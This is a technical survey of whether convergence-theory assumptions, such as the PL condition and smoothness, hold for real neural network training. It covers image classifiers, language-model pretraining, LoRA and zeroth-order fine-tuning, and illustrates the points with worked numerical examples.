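Most training code logs the gradient of a minibatch, the small random sample used for one step. On average, its squared norm exceeds the true squared norm, ‖∇L‖², by the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the batch size. If the variance is 4 and the batch size is 100, the excess is 0.04. In the last row of the table, the true squared norm is 0.0013, so the logged value would average 0.0413 and the ratio would come out as 5.2 instead of 0.162. The error is worst near a stationary point, where the true gradient approaches zero but the noise usually remains. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset avoids this error. Taking the inner product of the gradients from two independent minibatches requires less compute and gives ‖∇L‖² on average.

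Measuring the ratio along one path also does not show that the PL condition holds throughout the surrounding region. In the two-weight network, the ratio is at least 4.01 at every point of the run from (2, 0.1). But the ratio is zero at the saddle at the origin, which is within 2.003 of the start, so the condition fails in any ball of that radius or larger around the start. This matters only for forecasting another run, which may take a different path if its seed or step size differs.

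With LoRA, the ratio depends on which parameters the gradient is taken with respect to. *Train Less, Infer Faster* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the loss is half the squared distance between a weight matrix W and a target. As a function of W, this loss has a PL ratio of 1 everywhere. LoRA writes W as the original matrix plus a product AB and trains only A and B. When A and B are both zero, their gradients are zero but the loss is positive, so the ratio is zero. The two-weight network is the smallest example, with a ratio of 1 as a function of the product ab but a² + b² as a function of a and b. LoRA runs normally start with only one factor at zero, so they do not start at this point. But a ratio computed for W is still the wrong one for a run that trains A and B.

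### When the final loss stands in for L*

When L* is unknown, the usual substitute is the final training loss. If that loss is above the true L*, the gap in the denominator is too small and the ratio is too large.

The substitution does little harm in the successful run above, where it raises the lowest ratio from 0.144 to 0.157. It has a much larger effect in a second invented run, which also has step size 0.02 and a true minimum of zero but gets stuck at a loss of 0.40.

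| Step | Loss | Gradient norm | Ratio with L* = 0.40 | Ratio with L* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0400 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.308 |
| 70 | 0.5600 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.143 |
| 140 | 0.4400 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 210 | 0.4100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| 280 | 0.4025 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

The stuck run's ratio holds steady at 0.50 when its final loss is used as L*, which is higher than the successful run's ratio at any point, but it goes to zero when the true L* is used, so no positive μ fits. The run has settled into a bowl-shaped local minimum, and the ratio computed with the final loss measures only the curvature around that minimum.

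A run does not even have to settle to produce a positive ratio. Suppose k steps remain, the steps are small and the gradient does not grow later in the run. The remaining decrease in the loss is then at most about kη‖∇L‖², so the ratio computed with the final loss is at least

1/(2ηk)

on any landscape whatever, including an endless straight slope. With a step size of 0.001 and 230 steps to go, that is about 2.2.

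Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with a different quantity in *No Wrong Turns*. They trained each network twice with identical randomness, once to find its final weights and once to measure how well each minibatch gradient lined up with the direction to those weights. Gradient descent converges linearly if this alignment is good enough everywhere and the gradient is never too large relative to the remaining distance. The cosine of the angle was almost always positive. It stayed mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and was above 0.05 after the second epoch (pass through the training data) for a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text.

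But the steps of a random walk in a very high-dimensional space also have a positive cosine with the direction to the walk's end point. Guille-Escuret and colleagues calculate that this cosine is about 1/√k with k steps to go. At 10,000 steps that is 0.01, which is inside the range they measured on CIFAR-10, so a positive sign is weak evidence. They also point out that a random walk's cosine rises towards the end, whereas the cosine they measured stayed roughly constant for most of training. Two awkward functions they built for comparison produced negative values. The constancy is better evidence than the comparison with those functions, since the choice of end point does not explain it.

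A developer can limit the problem by bounding L* on both sides. If the loss cannot be negative, L* is at least zero, and it is at most the lowest loss that any run of the same model has reached. Using zero for L* gives a lower bound on the ratio, and using the lowest observed loss gives an upper bound. At the last checkpoint of the stuck run, these bounds are 0.003 and 0.50, so the measurement is inconclusive.

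### Image classifiers

Balboni and Bacciu tested PL theory on what they call mildly over-parameterised networks, where the number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of examples. They trained fully connected networks of six and nine layers, each 500 neurons wide, on between 50 and 500 random CIFAR-10 images. They used 80 steps of full-batch gradient descent, with several step sizes and three seeds, and set L* to zero, the cautious choice. At each epoch they used the previous epoch's PL ratio and smoothness estimate to calculate an upper bound on the current loss.

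In later epochs this bound was close to the actual loss. In early epochs the loss was far below the bound, so the theory was least informative when most of the learning happened. Close agreement is also easier to get in later epochs, because once the loss hardly changes from one epoch to the next, any prediction of a small change will be nearly right.

The discrepancy was larger for the smallest kernel eigenvalue. Proofs for wide networks bound this eigenvalue from below by allowing for how far the weights have moved. Balboni and Bacciu tracked the matrix of inner products between hidden-layer outputs, which is related to the tangent kernel but simpler. Under squared loss, its smallest eigenvalue stayed almost constant, while the theoretical lower bound dropped quickly and in several cases became useless after the first epochs. If this holds more widely, the bounds in existing theorems are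 far too low for ordinary networks, and the PL condition may hold where nobody can prove it. When they used the measured constants in a published bound on the difference between training and test loss, the bound came out above 20, although the loss lies between 0 and 1.

They analysed only configurations that ended with more than 12% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, because they wanted to study networks that learn. This filter removes the runs most likely to have had a vanishing ratio.

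Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, tracked the PL ratio, the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue and the drift (the distance of the weights from their starting point). They trained five-layer networks with squared loss to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, using 11,982 MNIST images, 250 steps of full-batch gradient descent and one seed. They used the final loss in place of L*. This distorts the ratio near the end of the run, and the first steps were erratic, so they took the lowest ratio between steps 20 and 200.

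| Width | Step size | Drift | Final loss | Lowest PL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.153 | 0.0661 | 5.12 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.178 | 0.0579 | 7.05 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.174 | 0.0489 | 6.87 |
| 1024 | 0.001 | 1.870 | 0.0652 | 4.60 |
| 1024 | 0.0005 | 0.158 | 0.0530 | 14.39 |

At width 512 the run converged at a linear rate, with the gap shrinking by about 1.5% per step over the middle of the run, or 93% in 180 steps. The kernel bound explains almost none of this speed. Aich and colleagues put the theoretical PL constant at about 0.06, which would guarantee a reduction of only 1% over the same 180 steps. Even that constant is too high, because they computed the eigenvalue on only 100 images, while their theorem uses the smallest eigenvalue for all 11,982 images, divided by the number of images. Adding images to a kernel can never raise its smallest eigenvalue before that division,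 so the constant for the full dataset is at most 0.0005.

At width 1024, the same step size took the network out of the local regime, the neighbourhood of the starting point where the kernel changes little. The drift rose to 1.870 and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue fell by 83%. Halving the step size reduced the drift to 0.158 and the fall in the eigenvalue to 26%, and the final loss was lower. The theorem has to assume that the run stays in its region, and these two runs show how easily an ordinary change of settings can break that assumption.

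The PL ratio hardly indicated that one run had left the local regime. It was 4.60 in that run, not far below the 5.12 of the narrowest network, which Aich and colleagues count as stable. This is a real example of the stuck-run problem. Another wide network started from the same weights but trained with a smaller step, and it reached a loss of 0.0530 at a distance of only 0.158 from the start. Any ball around the start that contains the first run also contains that point, so 0.0652 was too high a value for L*, even if L* is only the minimum within the region, as in their theorem. When the first run's loss was 0.001 above its final value, a reported ratio of 4.60 would have been at most 0.35 with L* set to 0.0530.

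Some of the ratio's increase to 14.39, which Aich and colleagues connect with the well-preserved kernel, may come from stopping the slower run earlier in its descent. Both runs had 250 steps, and halving the step size doubles the automatic minimum 1/(2ηk), from 2.2 to 4.3 at step 20.

They also trained a convolutional network with 736,293 parameters on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, using minibatch SGD with momentum and a decreasing step size. They computed the gradient over the full dataset after every epoch, which removes the minibatch problem. The lowest ratios for three seeds were 11.89, 6.99 and 8.01, so the figure to report is 6.99. The typical ratio was near 100, though they caution that the final-loss substitution may have inflated it. The drift was about 2.1, and the kernel was too large to check. The positive ratios are consistent with a local PL condition but don't show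 whether the kernel contributes to it.

### Language models

The one direct measurement on a language model gave a much less favourable result. In *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024) trained a three-layer LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on two small text collections. For the PL condition to hold at every point of the run, μ had to be between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. With β = 100, even μ = 10⁻⁷ gives a guarantee of a thousandfold reduction only after 6.9 billion steps. They too used the final loss as L*, but that error can only raise the ratio, so it doesn't explain the small values. The ratio was larger near the end of training, and they acknowledge that the condition may hold close to the solution. But using the final loss as L* produces a rise at the end on its own, so the rise is weaker evidence than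 the low values earlier in the run.

Islamov and colleagues argue more generally that PL is the wrong condition for practical networks. The mildest width requirement they know of for such results grows as n^1.5, where n is the number of examples. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, that is about 15 million neurons in a layer and billions of parameters. They propose the α-β condition instead. Let Lᵢ be the loss on example i, Lᵢ* its lowest possible value and θₚ the global minimum nearest to θ. The condition requires, for every example,

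∇Lᵢ(θ)·(θ − θₚ) ≥ α(Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(θₚ)) − β(Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ*)

with α greater than β and both positive. (This β has nothing to do with smoothness.) Without the last term, the negative gradient would have to point towards the minimum whenever the example's loss is higher than it is there. The last term loosens this enough to allow saddle points and local minima.

The resulting theorem is weaker. It guarantees only that SGD brings the expected gap down to a floor that includes 2β/(α − β) times σ², where σ² is the average amount by which L* exceeds the individual Lᵢ*. In one of the paper's two-variable examples, α is about 41.4, β is 40.4 and σ² is 0.317, so this term is about 26. The paper does not optimize the constants, but a floor that high guarantees nothing here, because the loss in this example never reaches 1.

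Islamov and colleagues tested the condition along the training paths of image classifiers, several larger benchmark models and two small Pythia language models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, during pretraining. They found values of α and β that worked in every case, but the test is lenient. They set Lᵢ* to zero, so the right-hand side becomes (α − β)Lᵢ(θ) − αLᵢ(θₚ). If the loss at the final weights is above zero on every minibatch, as it normally is for text, raising α and β together makes this expression as negative as one likes, so some pair will fit any finite list of measurements. The important measurement is how large the constants have to be, and they were larger for the big benchmark models than for the small classifiers. Islamov and colleagues also note that they could check the condition only along particular paths.

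No measurement of the PL ratio on a fine-tuning run, or on any transformer language model, seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The Pythia models and the transformer in *No Wrong Turns* were trained from scratch, and the quantities measured on them did not include the PL ratio. *SDS-LoRA* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2026) comes close to such a measurement. Its convergence theorem for a variant of LoRA assumes that a local PL condition holds around the pretrained weights and that the run never leaves the region where it holds. The paper uses a fine-tuning run of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to check another of the theorem's assumptions, that the subspaces containing the updates change slowly, but it does not report the PL ratio.

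The computation required is an obstacle, but not a prohibitive one for small datasets. A full-dataset gradient takes about as much computation as one epoch of training, so measuring it at ten checkpoints of a three-epoch run would roughly quadruple the run's total computation. Estimating the squared gradient norm from pairs of independent minibatches would take much less. L* would be harder to determine because the lowest cross-entropy that a given model can reach on a given fine-tuning set is unknown, so the developer would have to report a range of ratios.

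## Whether smoothness assumptions match real losses and optimizers

The measurements above mostly concern μ, but the speed that a PL theorem guarantees depends on the ratio μ/β, so the smoothness constant β matters as much. For a twice-differentiable loss, β is an upper bound on the curvature, measured as the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives).

### Four versions of the condition

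| Version | What it bounds | Theorems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Curvature at every parameter setting | Textbook rates and most stationary-point theorems |
| In a region | Curvature in a set such as a ball around the start | Local PL theorems, which must also show that the run stays inside |
| Along the path | Change in the gradient from one point of a run to the next | Step-by-step analyses of a particular run |
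| (L0, L1) | Curvature relative to the length of the gradient | Theorems about clipped or normalised gradients |

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) notes that convergence theorems usually assume a smoothness bound that holds everywhere, although their proofs generally need it only near the optimizer's path. A theorem's conclusion can therefore still hold when the bound fails elsewhere.

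The global smoothness assumption fails for ReLU networks because a ReLU neuron has a kink. Take a single weight w with input 1, target 1 and loss ½(max(0, w) − 1)². The slope is 0 for negative w and close to −1 just above zero. Two weights a millionth apart on either side of the kink have slopes that differ by about 1, so the smoothness constant β would have to be at least about a million, and closer pairs require an arbitrarily large β. The assumption also fails on any smaller region that contains the kink.

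Smoother activation functions remove the kinks, but the curvature still grows with the weights because layers multiply one another, as in the two-weight network. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, bound this growth for feedforward networks of any width and depth. The gradient changes at a rate no greater than a polynomial in the sizes of the weights, of degree 2h − 2 for h layers, and the loss falls at every step that is short enough relative to those sizes. For 32 layers the degree is 62, so doubling the weights can multiply the bound by 2⁶², or about 5 × 10¹⁸. The steps for which the theorem guarantees a lower loss may then be too short to be useful.

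Some theorems don't assume smoothness, but they guarantee slower convergence. In *A Novel Unified Parametric Assumption for Nonconvex Optimization*, Riabinin, Khaled and Richtárik (2025) assume that the gradient is sufficiently aligned with the direction to a set of minima, and they set each step using the gradient's length and the gap between the current loss and its minimum. Over K steps, the smallest gap reached shrinks like 1/K if the loss is smooth and like 1/√K if its gradients are only bounded. In both cases, it shrinks down to a floor that depends on how loosely the alignment holds. A tenfold improvement above that floor takes ten times as many steps with smoothness and a hundred times as many without it.

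### A bound that grows with the gradient

The (L0, L1) version lets the curvature grow without limit as long as the gradient grows too:

‖∇²L(θ)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇L(θ)‖

The function eˣ satisfies this condition with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1, since its second derivative equals its first, although no fixed β bounds its curvature. The condition also gives a reason for gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set length. Where the gradient is long, the curvature may be high, so a shorter step is safer. The 2020 paper that introduced the condition proved that clipping can be arbitrarily faster under it than gradient descent with a fixed step, and gave evidence from neural network training that the condition holds. Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues, in *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, cite similar evidence that recurrent networks break plain smoothness but satisfy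 a relaxed condition. Theorists continue to build on the condition, for example in *Optimizing (L0, L1)-Smooth Functions by Gradient Methods* (Vankov, Rodomanov and colleagues, 2025).

Later work contradicts the 2020 evidence. In *A theoretical study of the (L0,L1)-smoothness condition in deep learning*, Cooper finds that feedforward networks of depth two or more do not satisfy the condition under either squared or cross-entropy loss. Cooper's experiments in *An empirical study of the (L0, L1)-smoothness condition* also suggest that the condition does not hold.

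The (L₀, L₁) condition fails for the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)². At any minimum, ab = 1, the gradient is zero and the curvature is a² + b². The curvature is about a million at a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, and it grows without limit further along the curve of minima, so no choice of L₀ and L₁ covers all these points. The condition can still describe a particular training run, because a run from an ordinary start never goes near most of them. As with the α-β condition, some pair of constants fits any finite list of measurements, so a better test is whether the same pair also fits the next run.

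*Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) proposes bounding the curvature by the loss gap instead of the gradient, so that it is at most H₀ + H₁(L(θ) − L*). The paper proves this bound for several simple networks, including two-layer networks with a penalty on large weights, and shows that (L0, L1)-smoothness can fail even with the penalty. In the two-weight network, a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) adds 500,000λ to the loss at the point above but only about 1,000λ to the length of the gradient. The penalty grows as fast as the curvature, while the gradient grows more slowly.

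They also trained language models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and the estimated curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss early in training. Their estimate compares gradients from two different minibatches, so part of it is sampling noise divided by a very short step. In a longer run of the smallest model, this first phase accounted for about 20% of the total fall in the loss, and afterwards the curvature rose while the loss kept falling. That is the opposite of the relationship the condition suggests, and fine-tuning starts long after the first phase ends.

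### The edge of stability

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½Sx², with curvature S. Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS at each step. If S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows with every step. The general proof has the same limit. Smoothness guarantees that a step lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L‖²

which is positive only when β is below 2/η. For a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200.

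Experiments published in 2021 by Cohen and others showed that neural networks usually do not stay below the limit, even when training succeeds. The networks were trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step. The curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, a regime they called the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues describe one such run, of an image transformer trained with squared loss and a step size of 0.01. The curvature reached 200, the limit for that step size, at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, and the oscillations grew until the loss went up. Before the run could diverge, the curvature dropped below 200 and the oscillations died down. This cycle repeated, and the loss fell over thousands of steps.

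The drop in curvature comes from a term that the standard proof ignores. Let u be the direction of highest curvature S, and suppose the weights are displaced by x along u from the centre θ̄ of the oscillation. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ̄)

The second term drives the oscillation and averages out because x alternates in sign, but the third accumulates because x² is always positive. The third term pushes each step toward lower curvature as well as lower loss, and this push grows with the square of the oscillation. The oscillations therefore bring the curvature down, which keeps gradient descent stable.

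The same feedback appears in the two-weight network. With very small steps, the run from (2, 0.1) ends at a minimum where the curvature is 4.46. With a step size of 0.5, the curvature limit is 4, so the run cannot settle at that minimum. Its loss rises from 0.32 to 0.35 and 0.42, then drops to 0.07 and on to zero. Each overshoot shrinks a² − b², so the larger step size takes the run to a different minimum, near (1.57, 0.64), where the curvature is about 2.9.

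In a convergence proof, the step size is chosen to suit a given β, but in these runs the curvature adapts to the step size. Reducing the step from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit to 2,000, and the curvature may rise to that limit if the run is long enough. A developer can still meet the proof's conditions if the curvature along the path of gradient flow has a maximum and the step is small enough for it, but nobody knows that maximum in advance for a large network.

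Cohen and colleagues replace the oscillating path with its average, which they call a central flow. With one direction at the limit, it is

dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)]

where σ² is the variance of the oscillation. Only one value of σ² keeps S at 2/η, so they can solve for it. The result is gradient flow with the part along ∇S removed. The loss along this averaged path falls steadily even while the actual loss jumps up and down, and the predicted paths matched real runs closely on several architectures. Cohen and colleagues derive the flow by informal reasoning and cover only full-batch training. They also treat RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

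In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derive the central flow from a function of two consecutive iterates:

L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η)

The function's stationary points are exactly the points where gradient descent stays put and the pairs of points it alternates between. The same function yields a second model, rod flow, which tracks the oscillation's changing size instead of averaging over the oscillation. Regis and Chewi extend both models to momentum methods, including Adam and AdamW (Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step), and their experiments track training from the stable phase into the edge of stability.

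These models predict paths but do not yet replace the PL theorem. Along the central flow, the part of the gradient orthogonal to ∇S determines how fast the loss falls. That part can be zero even when the full gradient is not, so a PL-style proof would need a lower bound on it, which the ordinary PL condition does not give.

### Measuring smoothness in deep networks

In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured the quantities that convergence proofs rely on. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, and pre-trained the language models BERT and GPT-2 on the text datasets C4 and the Pile. They ran each task with both AdamW and SGD with momentum, using tuned learning rates (step sizes). For comparison, they also ran convex problems, where the theory should work.

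Smoothness was measured as the change in the gradient of the same minibatch before and after a step, divided by the length of the step. On two small networks, this ratio closely followed the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. In the deep-learning runs it stayed bounded, but in many cases the bound was between 10³ and 10⁶. The ratio rose whenever the learning rate fell, as expected at the edge of stability. With a constant learning rate, it typically dropped, then climbed and levelled off.

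With values this large, the theorems guarantee convergence only after a very large number of steps. With μ = 0.1, the 6,900 steps guaranteed at β = 100 become about 690,000 at β = 10⁴ and about 69 million at β = 10⁶. The bound for single-example SGD in the first section grows with the square of β, so its 3.5 million steps become 35 billion at β = 10⁴. These figures use the worst curvature for every step, and a proof that used a separate constant for each step would guarantee convergence in fewer steps.

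The second measurement tests the proof more directly. Tran and colleagues define the update correlation as the inner product of the step just taken with the gradient at the new point, computed on a fresh minibatch. A negative value means the loss is still decreasing in the direction of the step when the step ends. The standard analysis requires the update correlation to be negative on average. It was negative in the convex experiments but positive on average in every deep-learning experiment except GPT-2 on the Pile, where it became positive when they shuffled the data or switched to C4.

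A positive value means that the step overshot, but the loss can still fall. On the curve ½x², a step from −1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, and its update correlation is 0.75. For full-batch gradient descent, smoothness ensures a zero or negative correlation only if the step size is at most 1/β, the value used in the 6,900-step guarantee. Between 1/β and 2/β, the loss must still fall, but the correlation can have either sign. Minibatch noise also raises the average, because the random part of a step tends to carry the model up the walls of a steep valley. The measurement therefore contradicts the usual explanation of why the loss falls, but it doesn't show that every run used a step size above 2/β.

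Convergence arguments that assume convexity do not hold in general. Tran and colleagues divided the progress that a convex analysis would attribute to each gradient by the actual loss gap. A ratio of at least 1 would justify the usual convex argument, and a smaller positive ratio would only weaken the bound. The ratio stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for BERT, but was negative for GPT-2.

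They also tested an alternative that doesn't assume smoothness. The optimiser multiplies each proposed step Δ by a random number drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The expected change in the loss then exactly equals the expected inner product of Δ with the gradient at the new point. On GPT-2, the running total of this inner product closely followed the running total of the loss changes. Theorems that use this method cover losses with kinks, but they guarantee only that the average of gradients at nearby points is close to zero, which is weaker than reaching a stationary point.

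### The optimisers that developers use

Most of the proofs above concern plain gradient descent or SGD, whereas developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its typical gradient size, so the curvature that matters is that of the rescaled problem. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give its stability limit as

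(2/η − γ)(1 + m)/(1 − m)

with weight decay γ and momentum m. For a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and momentum of 0.9, this is about 3.8 million. A value of β measured in the original parameters cannot be compared with that limit.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs, on models of 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated training at several learning rates to find the rate at which it diverged. At many checkpoints this was close to the actual learning rate, so pre-training often runs at the edge of stability. The effect disappeared when the learning rate became small enough or the batch size fell below a threshold. They also found slightly negative curvature throughout pre-training, which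 they had to compensate for before simulating because it makes the quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate. Negative curvature is compatible with the PL condition but violates the local convexity that some theorems assume.

Learning-rate schedules and clipping change the algorithm further. The usual schedule raises the learning rate during a warm-up and lowers it towards the end. Alimisis and colleagues prove that, under their condition, gradient descent converges faster with a warm-up than with a fixed step, which supports the use of warm-up in practice. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, shows that when minibatch gradients are noisy and the clipping threshold is a fixed quantile of the gradient lengths, a bias remains however long training lasts. Removing the bias requires a schedule that changes both the quantile and the step size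 over time.

Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each weight matrix as a unit, replacing the matrix of updates with a nearby orthogonal one so the step has the same size in every direction. Shulgin analyses such methods with a separate (L0, L1) bound for each layer. Along training runs of NanoGPT, a small language model, these bounds fit the measured smoothness better than a single constant did, and the constants differed substantially between layers. Shulgin also proves a convergence result under the PL condition for the version without minibatch noise. Practical Muon only approximates the orthogonal matrix, and Shulgin proves that a cruder approximation requires smaller steps. Cai and colleagues leave open whether Muon trains language models at the edge of stability.

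### Whether fine-tuning is easier

Fine-tuning often uses small learning rates, small batches and short runs. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that small learning rates and small batches keep training away from the edge of stability. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is stable at curvatures up to 40,000. But such a small step also weakens the convergence guarantee. When η is at most 1/β, each step is guaranteed to remove only a fraction ημ of the remaining gap. With μ = 0.1, 5,000 steps are guaranteed to remove about 2.5% of the initial gap. To guarantee a thousandfold reduction in the same number of steps, μ would have to be about 28.

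A worst-case limit on step size can be far below what works in practice. One example comes from evolution strategies, which fine-tune a model by trying random changes to its weights and moving towards those that earn more reward. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a worst-case smoothness constant of about 2 × 10⁶, which allows steps of up to 5 × 10⁻⁷, yet its runs worked with steps 200 to 2,000 times as large. The paper attributes the difference to low average curvature along random directions, since only a few directions are steep. Correcting for this raises the limit to about 5, which is thousands of times larger than the steps used, so the corrected limit allows those steps but is little help in choosing them.

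Fine-tuning also starts from the curvature that pre-training leaves behind. Kalra and colleagues measured curvature in the direction of the training step for OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, by finding the step size at which the loss starts to rise. After an early drop, the curvature increased throughout pre-training and the shorter training stage that followed, as the learning rate fell. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that the pre-training learning rate may therefore influence how sensitive a model is to later fine-tuning. Even a small fine-tuning step may be large relative to the initial curvature.

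Few studies have measured smoothness directly during fine-tuning. *New Hybrid Fine-Tuning Paradigm for LLMs* estimates curvature in a 2026 experiment that trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, together with a LoRA module for 5,000 steps. It uses 100 random directions of unit length, and with such directions the formula as written gives the root-mean-square curvature over all directions. This can be up to about 11,000 times smaller than the worst-case curvature that a theorem requires. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) does estimate top eigenvalues, for LoRA on a Qwen3 model and a mathematics dataset, but only at the start of training and separately for each block of weights.

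With LoRA, the smoothness constant β also depends on α, a scaling factor that multiplies LoRA's correction and that developers choose freely. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) proves that the curvature at the start is proportional to α², on average over random starting weights. Doubling α makes that curvature four times as high and the largest stable step a quarter as long, so a value of β for one LoRA configuration doesn't carry over to another. No published measurement seems to compare the worst-case curvature along a whole language-model fine-tuning run with the optimiser's stability limit.

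Staying close to the pre-trained weights makes a local smoothness bound easier to defend, but it can conflict with the purpose of fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues trained the OLMo-2 model on mixtures of mathematics and pre-training text, and measured how large a step it could take before the loss on the pre-training text rose. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, typically improved most with high learning rates and little pre-training text, a combination that took the model past that limit. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held up best when the model stayed within the limit. For a local theorem to cover the runs that most improved GSM8K scores, its conditions would have to hold well outside the neighbourhood where the pre-training loss stays low.

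## Convergence theorems for fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights that already provide most of the model's ability, and it often changes them only a little. Theorems about fine-tuning formalize this by assuming that the network stays close to linear in its weights, that the change in the weights has low rank, or that the weights stay within a ball around their starting values. How much assurance such a theorem gives about a real run depends largely on whether its assumption holds in that run.

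### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

Write W₀ for the pre-trained weights and δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. If δ is small, each output of the network is close to its linear approximation,

f(W₀ + δ) ≈ f(W₀) + ⟨∇f(W₀), δ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for an inner product. The right-hand side is linear in δ, so squared loss and cross-entropy both become convex functions of δ. The tangent kernel stays at the value it has for the pre-trained model, and training amounts to regression on that model's gradients. For squared loss the PL condition then holds with μ equal to the kernel's smallest nonzero eigenvalue, as in ordinary least squares. This argument needs a small change rather than an extremely wide network.

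In the two-weight network, the accuracy of the linear approximation depends on the starting weights. From (2, 0.1), the smallest change that brings the linearised loss to zero leads to about (2.02, 0.50), where the true loss is only 0.00003. From (0.1, 0.1), the same calculation leads to (5.05, 5.05), where the true loss is about 300. The gradients at the second start are so small that bringing the linearised loss to zero requires a large change in the weights, and the approximation is inaccurate over that distance.

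In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), Malladi and colleagues tested whether language models stay in this kernel regime during fine-tuning. They used prompts that turn a classification task into filling in a missing word. According to *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024), those experiments support the linear approximation for many language tasks but not all. A developer who relies on the approximation therefore has to check that it holds for the task at hand.

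The kernel view also covers LoRA. In this analysis, the randomly initialized factor barely changes during training, so it acts as a fixed random projection and the loss is convex in the other factor, which starts at zero. Random projections preserve inner products only approximately, and Jang and colleagues note that the required rank therefore grows as 1/ε² for a tolerance ε. A tolerance of 0.1 requires a rank on the order of 100, but developers often use ranks between 4 and 16.

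### Training with forward passes only

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, a method that fine-tunes a model without backpropagation. It draws a random direction z, evaluates the loss a short distance along z on either side of the current weights, and moves the weights along z in proportion to the slope between the two values. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use only values of the loss. MeZO needs about as much memory as running the model, which makes it attractive for large models.

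Classical theory suggests that the zeroth-order method should be impractically slow. Let g be the true gradient and d the number of parameters. For a Gaussian z, the gradient estimate is approximately (g·z)z, which equals g on average but has an average squared length of (d + 2)‖g‖². With this estimate, the parabola bound for a β-smooth loss gives a safe step size and a guaranteed decrease per step that are both smaller by a factor of d + 2. In the example with β = 100 and μ = 0.1, gradient descent needed 6,900 steps for a thousandfold reduction. With 8 billion parameters, the zeroth-order version needs about 5.5 × 10¹³ steps.

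The MeZO analysis avoids the factor d by assuming that the curvature has a low effective rank. Suppose a matrix H bounds the curvature from above near the current point, its largest eigenvalue is β, and its eigenvalues add up to at most rβ. The quantity that matters for the step is then the average of (g·z)² zᵀHz, which works out as

‖g‖² tr(H) + 2gᵀHg ≤ (r + 2)β‖g‖²

The factor d + 2 becomes r + 2, where r is the effective rank. With an effective rank of 100, the example takes about 700,000 steps, regardless of the number of parameters. Random directions usually have little overlap with the few steep ones, so the noise in the estimate does little harm.

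To turn this into convergence to the minimum, the theorem also assumes the PL condition. Its guarantee therefore depends on μ, β and r together. We can't infer their individual values from fast training in practice, because a larger μ could compensate for a larger r. The paper's experiments, on models with up to 66 billion parameters, show that the method can reach useful accuracy, but they don't measure these constants. The newer work on evolution strategies, another zeroth-order method, relies on the same low average curvature.

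### LoRA in the kernel regime

Jang and colleagues keep the linear approximation but train both LoRA factors. The objective is the average loss on N examples, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, plus an optional penalty on the squared size of the factors. Because the change δ is now a product uvᵀ, the loss is not convex in u and v, and gradient descent might not reach a global minimum.

They prove that it need not, if the rank is high enough. Let K be the number of outputs for each example. Full fine-tuning always has a solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN, provided that it has a solution at all. If LoRA's rank satisfies

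r(r + 1)/2 > KN

then, after a small random change to the loss, every point with zero gradient and no downward curvature is a global minimum. LoRA then has no spurious local minima, meaning local minima that are not global.

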